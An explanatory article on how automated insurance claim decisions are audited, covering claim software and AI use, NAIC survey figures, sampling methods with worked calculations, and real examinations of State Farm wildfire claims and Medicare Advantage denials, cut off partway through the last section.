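# Auditing automated insurance claim decisions

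## How does software decide an insurance claim, and what is an audit of that decision?

An insurance claim is a policyholder's request that an insurer pay for a loss under their contract, the policy. Insurers now use software in many claim decisions. It extracts facts from documents, compares the loss with the policy, estimates the chance of fraud and pays simple claims without employee review. For harder claims, it prepares or suggests a decision, which an employee then makes. An audit of automated claim decisions examines afterward whether they were right under the policy, whether the insurer reached them lawfully and how often they were wrong.

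Home, car and health insurers all use such software. Much of the published detail about it comes from the United States. Each state there supervises the insurers that do business in it, and the state regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

### One claim from notice to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a home insurance customer finds her basement flooded after a drain backs up. She enters the date and cause in the insurer's app and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. Her report, called the notice of loss, opens a claim file, which will hold everything the insurer keeps about the claim, including forms, evidence, notes, letters and payment records.

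Software then turns the documents into data. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, picks the date, cause and repair cost out of the invoice and writes a short summary for the file. An image model may estimate the damage from the photographs. Insurers class language models as generative AI. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best warned state regulators in August 2026 that generative AI's output can sound confident when it is wrong, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). If the summary gives the wrong cause of loss, every later step may rely on that mistake.

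The coverage check often runs on fixed rules that people wrote in advance. One rule might stop the check if the policy had lapsed on the date of loss, and another might mark the loss as not covered if its cause appears among the exclusions. The same inputs always give the same answer. Health insurers have used such rules, in the form of decision trees, to approve treatments for some time, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from KFF, a US health policy research organisation. For the flooded basement claim, the rules need the policy and any endorsements, which are amendments that add or remove cover, because many home policies cover water from a backed-up drain only if the customer has bought an endorsement for it.

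Next, a predictive model gives the claim a fraud score. This kind of model uses patterns in past claims to calculate how likely a new claim is to have some property, in this case being fraudulent. A high score is a reason to pass the claim to an investigator, but it doesn't prove anything about the customer.

Routing is the step at which software sends a claim to automatic payment or to a human reviewer. The invented insurer uses a second predictive model for this, which estimates the chance that the policy does not cover the loss. Below a set threshold the software pays. Above it the model flags the claim and a person takes over. The basement claim lands above the threshold. A reviewer opens the file, sees the summary, the failed coverage check and the flag, and denies the claim. (How closely the reviewer looked is hard to establish afterwards, and often in dispute.)

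A program then fills in a template for the denial letter, or a language model drafts one, including the reason for the denial. If the reviewer had approved the claim, payment software would have sent the money. The customer can appeal to the insurer, where someone should look at the file again, and after that she can complain to the state regulator or sue. In US private health insurance, patients can also take a denial to an external reviewer independent of the plan, as KFF explains.

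Health insurers sometimes decide whether to cover a treatment before it starts, which is called prior authorization, or while it is under way. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* reviewed vendors' online offerings and found that developers most commonly market their tools to insurers for coverage decisions before, during and after care. If an insurer refuses beforehand, the patient may go without the treatment and nobody will send a bill, so an auditor who pulls only claims for payment will miss the case.

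An agent could carry out most of this chain by itself. Agents are programs that pursue a goal over several steps and use other software to do so. One might order the plumber's report, update the file, choose the route and issue the payment. Imsirovic worried that one error can set off others before a person has time to step in, but said that most insurers were still running agents as early pilots, largely in low-stakes work such as answering common questions. But the trade news site PYMNTS reports that the insurer Allianz Partners used agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes, while people kept the decision. Tools that agents could use to pay claims are also becoming more common. Imsirovic cited a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England of tools built for agents in all industries, in which the number of servers able to execute payments grew from about 46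 to more than 1,200 in a year.

### Deciding, recommending and informing

The NAIC's draft questionnaire for state examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, classifies software by how much it leaves to a person. In the August 2026 draft, *automation* involves no human intervention, *augmentation* suggests an answer to a human who makes the decision, and *support* provides information without suggesting a decision. At the invented insurer, an automatic payment is automation, the flag on the basement claim is augmentation, and the summary of the plumber's invoice is support.

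Augmentation and support are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. A summary that omits a fact in the customer's favour can determine the outcome just as a recommendation to deny can. Under the draft, insurers are asked to count models with "direct consumer impact", a category limited to those that automate or augment decisions about consumers. A tool that only retrieves or summarises documents could therefore be left out.

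Imsirovic told the regulators that predictive models are not inherently less risky than agents. The risk depends less on the type of software than on how important the decision is, how much the system does on its own, whether the insurer can explain a result, how fast the system can change and how much the insurer relies on a vendor.

### How many insurers use it

Regulators' surveys give the best figures, though they are becoming dated. Among car insurers, 135 of 193 companies used AI or machine learning in claims and another 20 were building models, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) summarised answers from 194 home insurers. Claims was again the most common use, at 54 percent.

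In those claims departments, home insurers used the software mainly to sort incoming claims and to find cases where someone else should pay (44 companies each), and to evaluate images of damage (36). Only two used it to set the settlement amount, and a couple more were looking into using it to approve or deny claims. Among car insurers, 50 used it to help determine the settlement. Gaffney's survey excluded simpler statistical models by design, so it understates how much calculation went into home claims even then.

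Health insurers have gone further. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) covers 93 companies that NAIC surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025. According to KFF, 84 percent of them were already using AI or machine learning. For individual health plans, 29 companies reported automatic decisions on claims that raised no suspicion of fraud. For prior authorization, 52 companies reported using AI for approvals and 9 for denials. The memo also lists claims adjudication at 62 percent "in production", but does not make clear whether that is a share of companies or of models. Because this survey included simpler statistical models, its totals are not directly comparable with those for home and auto insurance.

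The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. That figure covers insurers' whole business, not just claims. XBRL International's *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails in place* (2026) reports that the uses were mostly internal, such as extracting data and processing documents.

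All of these figures are counts of companies, so they can't be used to estimate how many claims software decides. An insurer that automates one sorting step counts the same as one that pays nine in ten claims without human review. The home survey also predates most insurers' use of language models, so present use is almost certainly higher.

### Who audits, and what they ask

The insurer is usually the first to check its claim decisions. Its quality reviewers reread closed claim files to look for mistakes, and some insurers also test their models. In Humphreys's survey, 59 health insurers said they audit their AI models and 25 said they do not.

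State regulators review how insurers treat their customers through market conduct examinations. Twelve states spent much of 2026 testing the NAIC questionnaire, some within examinations they had already planned. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the November draft, describes how the draft pairs questions with requests for documents so that examiners can check management's account of its own controls. Some states have broader powers. According to KFF, the Texas commissioner may inspect an automated system for reviewing the use of medical care at any time.

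State authority over health insurance has a large gap. Most Americans insured through an employer belong to plans that the employer funds itself. Federal law exempts private employers' self-funded plans from most state insurance rules, and the US Department of Labor oversees them. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes for older people and for people on low incomes, have their own rules, which auditors of those programmes use. For example, private insurers that run Medicare plans are not allowed to decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary by using an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances.

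Insurers also hire outside firms for audits, but how much these firms can examine depends partly on contracts, because the insurer often does not own the software. Third parties had developed 42 percent of the 2,413 models in Gaffney's survey, and Imsirovic observed that the right to test a vendor's model can be hard to obtain.

These auditors may open the same claim file with different questions in mind.

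- **Was this outcome right under the policy?** The auditor takes the policy in force on the date of loss and the evidence in the file, and decides the claim afresh. An external reviewer of a health denial does much the same for a single patient.
- **Was the procedure lawful?** Here the auditor compares what the insurer did with what the law demands of it, such as deadlines, reasons and the qualifications of whoever said no. Illinois, for instance, lets only a "clinical peer" deny care as medically unnecessary. An algorithm that did so alone would break that law even if every one of its denials was medically sound.
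- **How often does the fault occur?** One file cannot answer this. The auditor has to define a population, meaning the full set of claims to which the answer will apply, and then examine all of it or a sample.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. KFF describes a case in which the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk, without judging the medical necessity of each. That complaint is about procedure, and some of the denials may still have been correct. The settlement set up a fund for patients whose claims the administrator had improperly denied, and to pay the right people, someone has to review the outcome of each claim.

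### Auditing the model and auditing the system

The invented insurer closes 50,000 home claims a year. Its policies do not cover 2,500 of them. The routing model flags 90 percent of the uncovered claims and 5 percent of the covered ones, with these results:

| | Flagged: human review | Not flagged: automatic payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered | 2,250 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Covered | 2,375 | 45,125 | 47,500 |
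| All claims | 4,625 | 45,375 | 50,000 |

The model flags 90 percent of uncovered claims and 5 percent of covered ones, but covered claims are so much more numerous that they make up slightly more than half of all flagged claims. Reviewers therefore need to check each flagged claim, because denying them all would wrong 2,375 customers a year.

A *model audit* tests what a model outputs for given inputs. At this insurer, it would produce the 90 percent and 5 percent figures.

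In a *system audit*, auditors examine the decisions produced by the whole system, meaning the model together with its data, rules, thresholds, routing, human reviewers, letters, payments and appeals. At this insurer, they would start from payments and denials and work back to their causes.

The customer with the flooded basement shows why the insurer needs both. Her claim was wrongly denied because the coverage rules used an outdated edition of her endorsement, which covered water from a failed sump pump but not from a backed-up drain. The edition in force on the day of the loss covered both. The reviewer saw that the coverage check had failed but had no sign that the edition was outdated. The same fault affects 250 of the year's claims, or 0.5 percent. These are separate from the 250 uncovered claims that the software paid, and the matching number is a coincidence. An auditor could confirm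 both of the routing model's rates exactly in a model audit without ever seeing the endorsement.

State examiners could also miss it. Version 7.0 of the NAIC questionnaire, which regulators were due to consider for adoption in mid-November 2026, lets them leave rule-based systems out of their AI inquiries. According to Legal 500, this is because insurers' rate filings already give regulators enough oversight of such systems. But rate filings cover the prices insurers charge, and an old endorsement in a coverage check would not appear in one.

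## How many claims must an auditor read?

No auditor can read all 50,000 home claims that the invented insurer closes in a year. If errors are rare, a random sample of 109 files is usually enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 7 percent of the claims contain a given kind of error. An insurer with ten times as many claims would not need a larger sample.

State examiners in the US use a two-step method from the NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook*. They first read a small acceptance sample. If it doesn't rule out a high error rate, they read a second, larger sample to measure the rate. Some states have written the handbook into their own rules. Florida adopted the 2023 edition in the Florida Administrative Code's *NAIC Market Regulation Handbook Adopted*. Washington State uses whichever edition is in effect when the work begins, under the Washington Administrative Code's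 *Procedures manuals*.

The sampling figures in the 2017 edition probably still stand. The sampling chapter, Chapter 14 in that edition, is Chapter 17 in the 2025 edition, but it has the same thirteen headings in the contents list in NAIC's *Overview of Market Regulation Oversight*, and none of the changes in NAIC's *2025 Release of the Market Regulation Handbook* (2025) concerns sampling.

### Choosing the population and scoring the files

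The auditor starts by defining the population. At the invented insurer, "all home claims closed this year" includes the 45,375 claims that the software paid automatically. A sample of 109 from that population would contain only about ten claims that a person reviewed, too few to judge the reviewers. To judge them, the auditor should sample from the 4,625 flagged claims instead. NAIC gives a similar example, in which a national sample of 500 fire claims happens to include seven from one state. Those seven claims are hardly any evidence about that state, even if the full sample is good evidence about the company as a whole.

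The auditor also has to decide what counts as one item. A car accident that injures three people may appear three times in the insurer's data. That is correct if the auditor is sampling claimants, but an auditor sampling accidents must remove the extra entries. Otherwise, this accident is three times as likely to be sampled as one with a single claimant.

The result applies only to the population the auditor sampled. According to NAIC, files from a Chicago office can't support a conclusion about an office in Philadelphia. For the same reason, last year's claims are poor evidence about this year's if the insurer has since changed its software.

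The auditor marks each file as a pass or a fail on each test. The flooded basement claim fails the test of whether the outcome was right under the policy, but it may still pass a test of whether the insurer answered in time. The auditor keeps a separate error rate for each test and counts a failed file once in that rate, even if it contains several faults.

The calculations below assume that the auditor scores the files correctly. An auditor who checked the basement claim against the same outdated endorsement the software used would mark the decision correct, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

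### Three ways to draw the files

In *random sampling*, every claim in the population has the same chance of being selected. The auditor numbers the claims from 1 to 50,000 and uses a random number generator to pick 109 of them.

*Systematic sampling* selects files from a list at intervals. To get 50 files out of 5,000, the auditor picks a random starting point and then takes every hundredth file. A fixed interval can coincide with a pattern in the list, such as a batch of similar claims that arrives at the same point every week. NAIC also describes a version in which the interval changes after each file. To get 400 files out of 20,000, the examiner moves ahead a random number of files, from 1 to 99, each time, so the gaps average about 50.

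In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the population into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. This lets the auditor include enough claims from a small but important group, such as those from one processing centre. If the groups' shares of the sample differ from their shares of the population, the auditor has to weight the results before combining them.

### The acceptance sample for 50,000 claims

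Suppose 7 percent of the invented insurer's claims, or 3,500, contained the error. A random sample of 109 would contain between seven and eight errors on average, but might contain fewer by luck. The auditor calculates how often luck alone would produce as few errors as the sample contained. If this would happen less than 5 percent of the time, the auditor concludes that the true rate is below 7 percent and stops.

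The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite population without putting anything back. With N claims, K of them wrong, and n files in the sample, the probability of finding exactly k errors is

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Here N is 50,000, K is 3,500 and n is 109.

These numbers are awkward to calculate by hand. But taking 109 claims out of 50,000 barely changes the mix of those that remain, so the auditor can treat each draw as an independent event with a 7 percent chance of an error. This gives the simpler binomial formula:

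P(k) = C(109, k) × 0.07ᵏ × 0.93¹⁰⁹⁻ᵏ

For no errors, the formula gives 0.04 percent. For one, two and three errors it gives 0.30, 1.22 and 3.29 percent. The chance of three errors or fewer is the sum of all four, about 4.85 percent. NAIC's table, which uses the exact method, has 4.8 percent:

| Errors in 109 files | Share of sample | Chance of this many or fewer if the true rate is 7% | Second sample? |
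|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | No |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.3% | No |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.6% | No |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.8% | No |
| 4 | 3.7% | 11.4% | Yes |
| 5 | 4.6% | 21.7% | Yes |

An auditor can therefore stop if the sample contains three errors, but must read more claims if it contains four. Four errors is only 3.7 percent of the sample, but a population with a true error rate of 7 percent would produce four or fewer errors in about one sample in nine, which is too often to rule out that rate.

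The 95 percent confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is. If auditors applied the procedure to many insurers whose true error rate was exactly 7 percent, they would wrongly clear about one in twenty. The confidence level doesn't mean that this insurer has a 95 percent chance of being below 7 percent. To work out that chance, the auditor would also need to estimate, before opening any files, how common high error rates are among insurers.

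The number of files an auditor must read depends little on the number of claims in the population. NAIC's table lists 76 files for a population of 200 claims, 105 for 1,000, and 109 for anything from 10,000 to 50,000. The table contains some mistakes. For populations of 3,500 and 5,000, it lists three errors as a reason for a second sample, but the chances beside them, 4.8 and 4.9 percent, are below NAIC's cut-off of 5 percent.

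### False alarms, and the temptation of a smaller sample

The acceptance sample can go wrong in two ways. In a *failed alarm*, the auditor stops although the true error rate is 7 percent or more, which leaves customers with a problem that nobody investigates. A *false alarm* means the auditor takes a second sample although the true rate is below 7 percent, which uses up time. NAIC considers failed alarms the worse mistake for a regulator, and the 5 percent cut-off keeps them rare.

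False alarms are common as a result. If an insurer's true error rate is 3 percent, well within the tolerance level, the binomial formula gives a 59 percent chance of three errors or fewer in 109 files. That leaves a 41 percent chance that the insurer must go through the longer audit with a second sample.

Some auditors use a much smaller first sample and stop only if they find no errors at all. The smallest sample that works for a large population is the smallest n for which 0.93ⁿ is below 5 percent, which is 42. For a population of 200, NAIC gives 38. These samples protect against failed alarms as well as the larger ones do, but a single error sets off the second stage:

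| True error rate | Chance of a second sample after reading 109 files and allowing three errors | Chance of a second sample after reading 42 files and allowing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 34% |
| 3% | 41% | 72% |
| 5% | 80% | 88% |
| 7% | 95% | 95% |

NAIC advises against general use of the zero-error sample because too many sound processes need a second sample, so the method saves little work. NAIC allows it when examiners have reason to expect a low error rate.

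How much work a larger first sample saves depends on the size of the second sample. Suppose the true rate is 3 percent and a second sample adds 203 files. An auditor who starts with 109 files will read 193 on average, and one who starts with 42 will read 189, which is nearly the same. If the second sample adds 457 files, the averages are 298 and 372, so the larger first sample saves the auditor 74 files on average.

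At the invented insurer, the software wrongly paid 250 claims and wrongly denied another 250 because of the outdated endorsement. If it made no other errors, its error rate would be 1 percent, and it would pass an acceptance sample of 109 claims 98 percent of the time, even though a single fault had led it to deny 250 customers' valid claims.

### The second sample

Four errors in the first sample mean only that the auditor can't yet exclude an error rate of 7 percent, not that the insurer has broken any rule. The auditor uses the second sample to estimate the rate itself within a chosen margin of error.

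For a large population, the number of files is

n = z²p(1 − p) / E²

Here p is the auditor's guess at the error rate and E is the margin of error, both written as fractions. The value of z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95 percent. The auditor may choose a lower confidence level for the second sample than for the first, but NAIC says it must be at least 90 percent.

Suppose the auditor wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points either way. If the auditor has no idea of the true rate, 50 percent is the safe guess, because p(1 − p) is largest there. The formula then gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03², or 1,067 files. If the auditor has good reason to expect a rate near 5 percent, it gives 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.03², or 203 files. NAIC's handbook gives both results and suggests using the first sample to make the guess.

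A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise than planned. An auditor who expects 5 percent, reads 203 files and finds errors in 20 percent of them has a margin of about 5.5 points, not 3. The auditor must therefore calculate the margin again from the rate that the sample actually shows:

E = z × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

The last factor corrects for the size of the population, and matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of it. In NAIC's worked example, examiners check 400 of 20,000 home insurance policies and find that the insurer overcharged on 21, or 5.25 percent. The correction is 0.99 and the margin of error is 2.16 percentage points, so the examiners can be 95 percent confident that the true share lies between 3.09 and 7.41 percent.

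A margin of 3 points may be too wide for the decision. If the auditor of the invented insurer reads 203 files and finds ten errors, the estimate is 4.9 percent and the interval runs from about 2 to 8 percent. The auditor has read 312 files in all and still can't tell whether the rate is above or below 7 percent. A margin of 2 points would have taken 457 files in the second sample, and a margin of 1 point would have taken more than 1,800. Halving the margin takes about four times as many files, so it is best to decide how exact the answer must be before opening any.

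### Where the 7 percent comes from

NAIC describes the 7 percent as a historical benchmark for claims. The benchmark for insurers' other practices, such as selling and pricing, is 10 percent. The handbook's sampling chapter contains no study or calculation that leads to either number.

The benchmark matters because many states define an unfair claims practice partly by how often it happens. NAIC writes model laws, which are templates that each state may enact or change. Under two of them, the Unfair Trade Practices Act and the Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act, an insurer can break the law by doing something "with such frequency to indicate a general business practice". One late letter would not normally meet that test. NAIC presumes that a claims error rate above 7 percent does, unless a state's courts have set another standard. It strongly encourages states with such laws to use the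 same figure.

The 7 percent figure is therefore both a tolerance level and a legal benchmark. As a tolerance level, it is the error rate that the acceptance sample must rule out, and it helps to set the sample size. As a legal benchmark, it is the rate above which the regulator presumes a general business practice. NAIC warns examiners not to confuse the two. An auditor who finds eight errors in an acceptance sample of 109 has a sample error rate of 7.3 percent, but needs the larger second sample to show that the population rate is over 7 percent.

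The benchmark does not give insurers permission to get up to 7 percent of claims wrong. NAIC's *Revisions to Section D. Standards of Chapter 14—Sampling* (2014), a draft of the chapter, says that the tolerance levels do not create a "safe harbor". NAIC chose them so that a small first sample would seldom miss a large number of violations, not to reflect how much misconduct the law allows. The same section of the 2017 edition omits the safe harbor paragraph but keeps the legal point behind it, that under many state laws every violation counts, however rare. In those states, the error rate serves to estimate how many violations there are.

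Even a wrongful denial rate below the 7 percent benchmark can affect many people. At the invented insurer, a rate of 6 percent would affect 3,000 customers a year, each of whom would still have a valid claim under their own policy.

### Checking the insurer's list

An auditor usually draws the sample from a list that the insurer has prepared. If the list is incomplete, random selection won't make up for the missing claims. Suppose a list of the invented insurer's paid claims were mislabelled as all closed claims. It would leave out the basement claim and the other 249 denials that the endorsement caused, so the auditor wouldn't find any of them even by reading every file on the list.

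NAIC calls this problem pre-selection. In its example, company programmers reduce 500,000 policies to a list of 500, and the examiners pick 50 from that. The list might omit one postal district, two weeks in May or every claim that the insurer closed without payment, even if nobody intended it. Examiners can cause the same bias by skipping the files on the bottom shelf, which may all belong to one employee.

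NAIC's historical example is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which predicted that Alfred Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt in the US presidential election. Roosevelt won more than 60 percent of the vote. The magazine had sampled from lists of telephone and car owners, who were richer than other voters.

To check a list for completeness, the auditor compares it with totals from elsewhere, which NAIC calls control totals. For US insurers there are several:

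- The annual financial statement gives the amount that the insurer paid on claims in each state. The payments on a list of paid claims should add up to roughly the same sum.
- Insurers also report claims data to regulators in a separate Market Conduct Annual Statement.
- The regulator has its own record of complaints, so an examiner can see whether every claim behind a complaint is on the list.

These totals rarely match to the dollar, because insurers compile them for different purposes. Reconciling them is slow and expensive, and NAIC lets examiners skip this step when they trust the data and the numbers look about right. Skipping it seems risky where software decides claims, since one wrong filter in a database query can remove a whole category of claims. The system's own logs can supply another total if they are complete.

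The auditor should also check the entries themselves. A payment of $70,000 under a policy with a $50,000 limit means at least one number is wrong. A yearly premium of $30 where the average is $800 may be correct but should be checked. The NAIC tells examiners to repair such records instead of deleting them, because claims with bad data may differ from the rest. If one processing centre's data can't be repaired, the examiner can leave the centre out, but the conclusion must then not cover it.

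Sometimes no usable list of claims exists. Examiners can still read whatever files they can get and cite the violations in them, but they can't use those files to estimate the violation rate across all claims. Finding ten violations in 20 files that they did not choose at random does not show that half of all files have violations.

It is safer for the auditor to hold the list. Commonwealth Automobile Reinsurers (CAR), which runs the Massachusetts pool for vehicle risks that insurers pass on, audits the companies that handle the pool's commercial claims. Under CAR's *Commercial Claims Performance Standards* (2026), its auditors draw 220 claims at random from CAR's own statistical database, 55 for each of four types of cover, and the company must then produce the files. The companies report the data in that database, so it would lack any claim a company never reported, but a company can't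 tailor the list to an audit. CAR penalizes a company that handles fewer than 80 percent of its pool claims in line with CAR's standards, a much lower pass mark than NAIC's benchmark would suggest.

### A real examination: the Los Angeles wildfire claims

In January 2025 two wildfires, the Palisades and Eaton fires, destroyed thousands of buildings in Los Angeles County. After complaints from survivors, California's regulator examined how the state's largest home insurer, State Farm General, had handled their claims. The findings concern the work of human adjusters, not software, but an examiner could sample automated decisions in the same way. California Department of Insurance's *Website Published Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination* (2026) gives these figures:

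| Group | Files read | Alleged violations | Size of the insurer's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open claims | 70 | 181 | 3,978 |
| Closed claims | 70 | 71 | 5,336 |
| Smoke and ash damage, whether open or closed | 70 | 134 | 2,900 |
| Customer had complained to the company | 10 | 10 | 87 |
| General findings, not tied to a file | – | 2 | – |
| Total | 220 | 398 | – |

The examiners chose the files at random within each group. Their samples of 70 were smaller than the 107 or 108 files that NAIC's table lists for populations of about this size. The sample of ten was too small to clear the insurer. If 7 percent of the 87 claims it came from had been faulty, all ten files would still have been clean nearly half the time.

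The population figures came from State Farm's lists. The regulator's claims tracker gives an independent total of about 11,300 residential claims (California Department of Insurance, *California takes legal action against State Farm after investigation finds widespread mishandling*, 2026). The closed and open lists together contain 9,314 claims, and all four lists contain 12,301. Overlap may explain part of the difference, since a smoke claim is also either open or closed. Timing may explain more, because the examination covered claims up to the end of July 2025 and the tracker figure appeared in May 2026. An auditor would want to explain the difference before relying on the lists.

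The 398 violations average 1.8 per file, but an error rate counts each file once, as a pass or a fail. By that count, the California Department of Insurance found at least one violation in 114 of the 220 files, or 52 percent. The rate across all of State Farm's wildfire claims could differ, because the examiners took 70 files from each of the three large groups regardless of its size. Even the weighting most favourable to State Farm would give an estimate of about 40 percent, far above 7 percent.

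Hey SoCal's *Insurance regulators allege State Farm mishandled wildfire claims* reports that State Farm objected to what it called a "thin sample" and said that most of the problems were administrative. The sample size is a weak objection to the overall finding, because a true error rate below 7 percent would practically never produce 114 bad files out of 220.

The objection is stronger against some of the individual charges. The examiners cited 20 unreasonably low settlement offers. Even if each was in a different file, that is 9 percent of the sample, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true rate could be above or below 7 percent. The most frequent charge was late or missing letters about delays. The 79 instances could have come from as many as 36 percent of the files, or from far fewer if some files had several.

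State Farm also pointed out that the examination led to about $40,000 in extra payments, while it had paid more than $5.7 billion on the fires. These sums aren't comparable, because the first came from 220 files and the second from more than 13,700 home and car claims.

The company accepted many of the findings, including all 79 about the letters, but called them oversights in individual files. It denied any "general practice" of mishandling claims or deliberately underpaying them, according to CBS News' *California says State Farm violated the law in handling of insurance claims*. The violations were still allegations when the regulator published them in May 2026, and a hearing before an administrative law judge was to follow.

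The California Department of Insurance (2026) alleged more than 430 violations in its formal accusation, including 34 that it had found through customers' complaints. Those 34 can increase the penalty, which may reach $5,000 for each violation, or $10,000 for a wilful one. An auditor can't use them to estimate the error rate, because people who complain are not a random sample of customers.

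## What does a random sample miss when the same software decides every claim?

A random sample of all claims can show how common errors are, but it will often miss a fault that affects only a few claims. The overall error rate can also be low while a large share of denials are wrong. Both problems matter more when software helps decide every claim, because it repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur. Auditors can reduce these problems by sampling denials and payments separately and by taking new samples after each software change. Once they understand a software error, they can search every claim for it.

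### A fault that affects one claim in 200

The outdated endorsement at the invented insurer caused 250 wrongful denials in a year of 50,000 claims, or 0.5 percent. Any one file drawn at random has a 99.5 percent chance of being free of the fault. For an acceptance sample of 109 files, the chance that none of them has it is

0.995¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.58

The auditor therefore misses the fault completely 58 percent of the time. In another 32 percent of samples, only one file has the fault, and one error doesn't look like a pattern. Four errors lead to a second sample, but the fault alone would produce that many in only about one in 400 audits. The auditor would have to read about 600 files to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one affected file.

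The acceptance sample is working as intended here, since its purpose is to rule out an error rate of 7 percent. Human errors at a rate of 0.5 percent would be just as hard to detect. But these 250 denials all have the same cause, unlike 250 errors by different employees, so the insurer could have prevented all of them with one correction.

The fault is also confined to customers who have the newer endorsement and a backed-up drain, and it may affect all of them. An auditor who sampled only that group might find it in the first file.

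Overall figures can hide concentrations like this in real insurance too. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people who would otherwise use the US government's Medicare insurance. These insurers denied 7.7 percent of prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The rate was 65 percent for stays in long-term care hospitals and 54 percent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to federal data in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. These denials may be correct, but a random sample of all requests would contain few of them to check.

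### Errors as a share of what?

Suppose the invented insurer's reviewers correct only one in five of the routing model's flags on covered claims. This calculation leaves out the endorsement fault and assumes that reviewers deny every flagged claim that is uncovered. The model flags 2,375 covered claims, of which the reviewers pay 475 and deny 1,900. They also correctly deny 2,250 uncovered claims, so 46 percent of their 4,150 denials are wrong.

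The software also pays 250 uncovered claims by mistake, which brings the insurer's total to 2,150 errors in 50,000 claims. Its error rate is 4.3 percent, below the 7 percent benchmark.

| Question | Errors | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is any decision wrong? | 2,150 | 50,000 closed claims | 4.3% |
| How often is a denial wrong? | 1,900 | 4,150 denials | 46% |
| How often does a customer with a valid claim get a denial? | 1,900 | 47,500 covered claims | 4.0% |
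| How often is an automatic payment wrong? | 250 | 45,375 automatic payments | 0.6% |

All four rates are correct, but only the second is the chance that a customer's denial letter is wrong. The first is low mainly because the insurer receives many simple claims, which the software pays correctly. If the insurer took on another 50,000 such claims and paid them all correctly, its overall error rate would halve, but it would still wrongly deny 1,900 customers.

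An auditor can read more randomly chosen files and still miss a high error rate among denials. An acceptance sample of 109 claims would contain about nine denials, four of them wrong on average, and would lead the auditor to take a second sample 69 percent of the time. But a second sample of 457 files would typically put the overall error rate between about 2.4 and 6.2 percent, and the auditor would correctly conclude that it was below the benchmark. A sample of 109 denials, by contrast, would contain about 50 errors.

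### Sampling denials and payments separately

The auditor can get both the overall rate and the denial rate from a stratified sample. Suppose the results are these:

| Group | Claims | Files read | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 4,150 | 200 | 92 | 46% | 1,909 |
| Automatic payments | 45,375 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 227 |
| Payments after human review | 475 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
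| Total | 50,000 | 450 | 93 | – | 2,136 |

Dividing 93 errors by 450 files would give 21 percent, which is far too high for the insurer as a whole. Denials make up 44 percent of the sample but only 8 percent of the claims. The auditor has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all claims:

p = Σ (Nₕ / N) × pₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of claims in group h, N is the number of all claims, and pₕ is the error rate in the group's sample. The result is 0.083 × 0.46 + 0.9075 × 0.005 + 0.0095 × 0, or 4.3 percent. The margin of error combines the groups in a similar way:

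E = z × √( Σ (Nₕ / N)² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

where nₕ is the number of files read in the group. At 95 percent confidence, this gives about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample of 450 claims. The gain is larger for denials. The stratified sample gives their error rate to within 7 points, while a simple random sample would contain only about 37 denials and have a margin of about 16.

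The 1.1-point figure is somewhat optimistic, because the formula works badly when a group's sample contains only one or two errors. For one error in 200 automatic payments, an exact calculation gives an error rate ranging from almost zero to 2.8 percent, and the upper end would mean more than 1,200 claims. An auditor who cares about wrong payments should read more of the automatic payments.

Separate samples also make the endorsement fault easier to find. The 250 claims it affects are 0.5 percent of all claims but about 6 percent of denials, so a sample of 200 denials would include about a dozen of them.

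### The inspector general's review of Medicare denials

The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), used a stratified sample to check denials in Medicare Advantage for its 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Investigators listed every denial that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, nearly 283,000 in all. They sorted the list into seven strata by type of denial and by how many denials the insurer had issued, then drew 250 refusals to authorize care and 250 refusals to pay for care that a patient had already received.

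The investigators took relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials, to limit those insurers' paperwork, and used weights to correct for this. Each file from the insurer with the most payment denials represented about 2,150 denials, compared with 140 for each file from the five insurers with the fewest.

The insurers' databases listed far too many payment denials, so they were a poor denominator. The investigators discarded 70 of the 500 files, nearly all of them payment denials. Some were duplicates, and others were bills that the provider had never expected the insurer to pay. This correction reduced the estimated number of payment denials from about 270,000 to 160,000.

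Specialists in Medicare's coverage and billing rules read the remaining 430 files, and physicians also read the 162 that raised a question of medical necessity. The results were:

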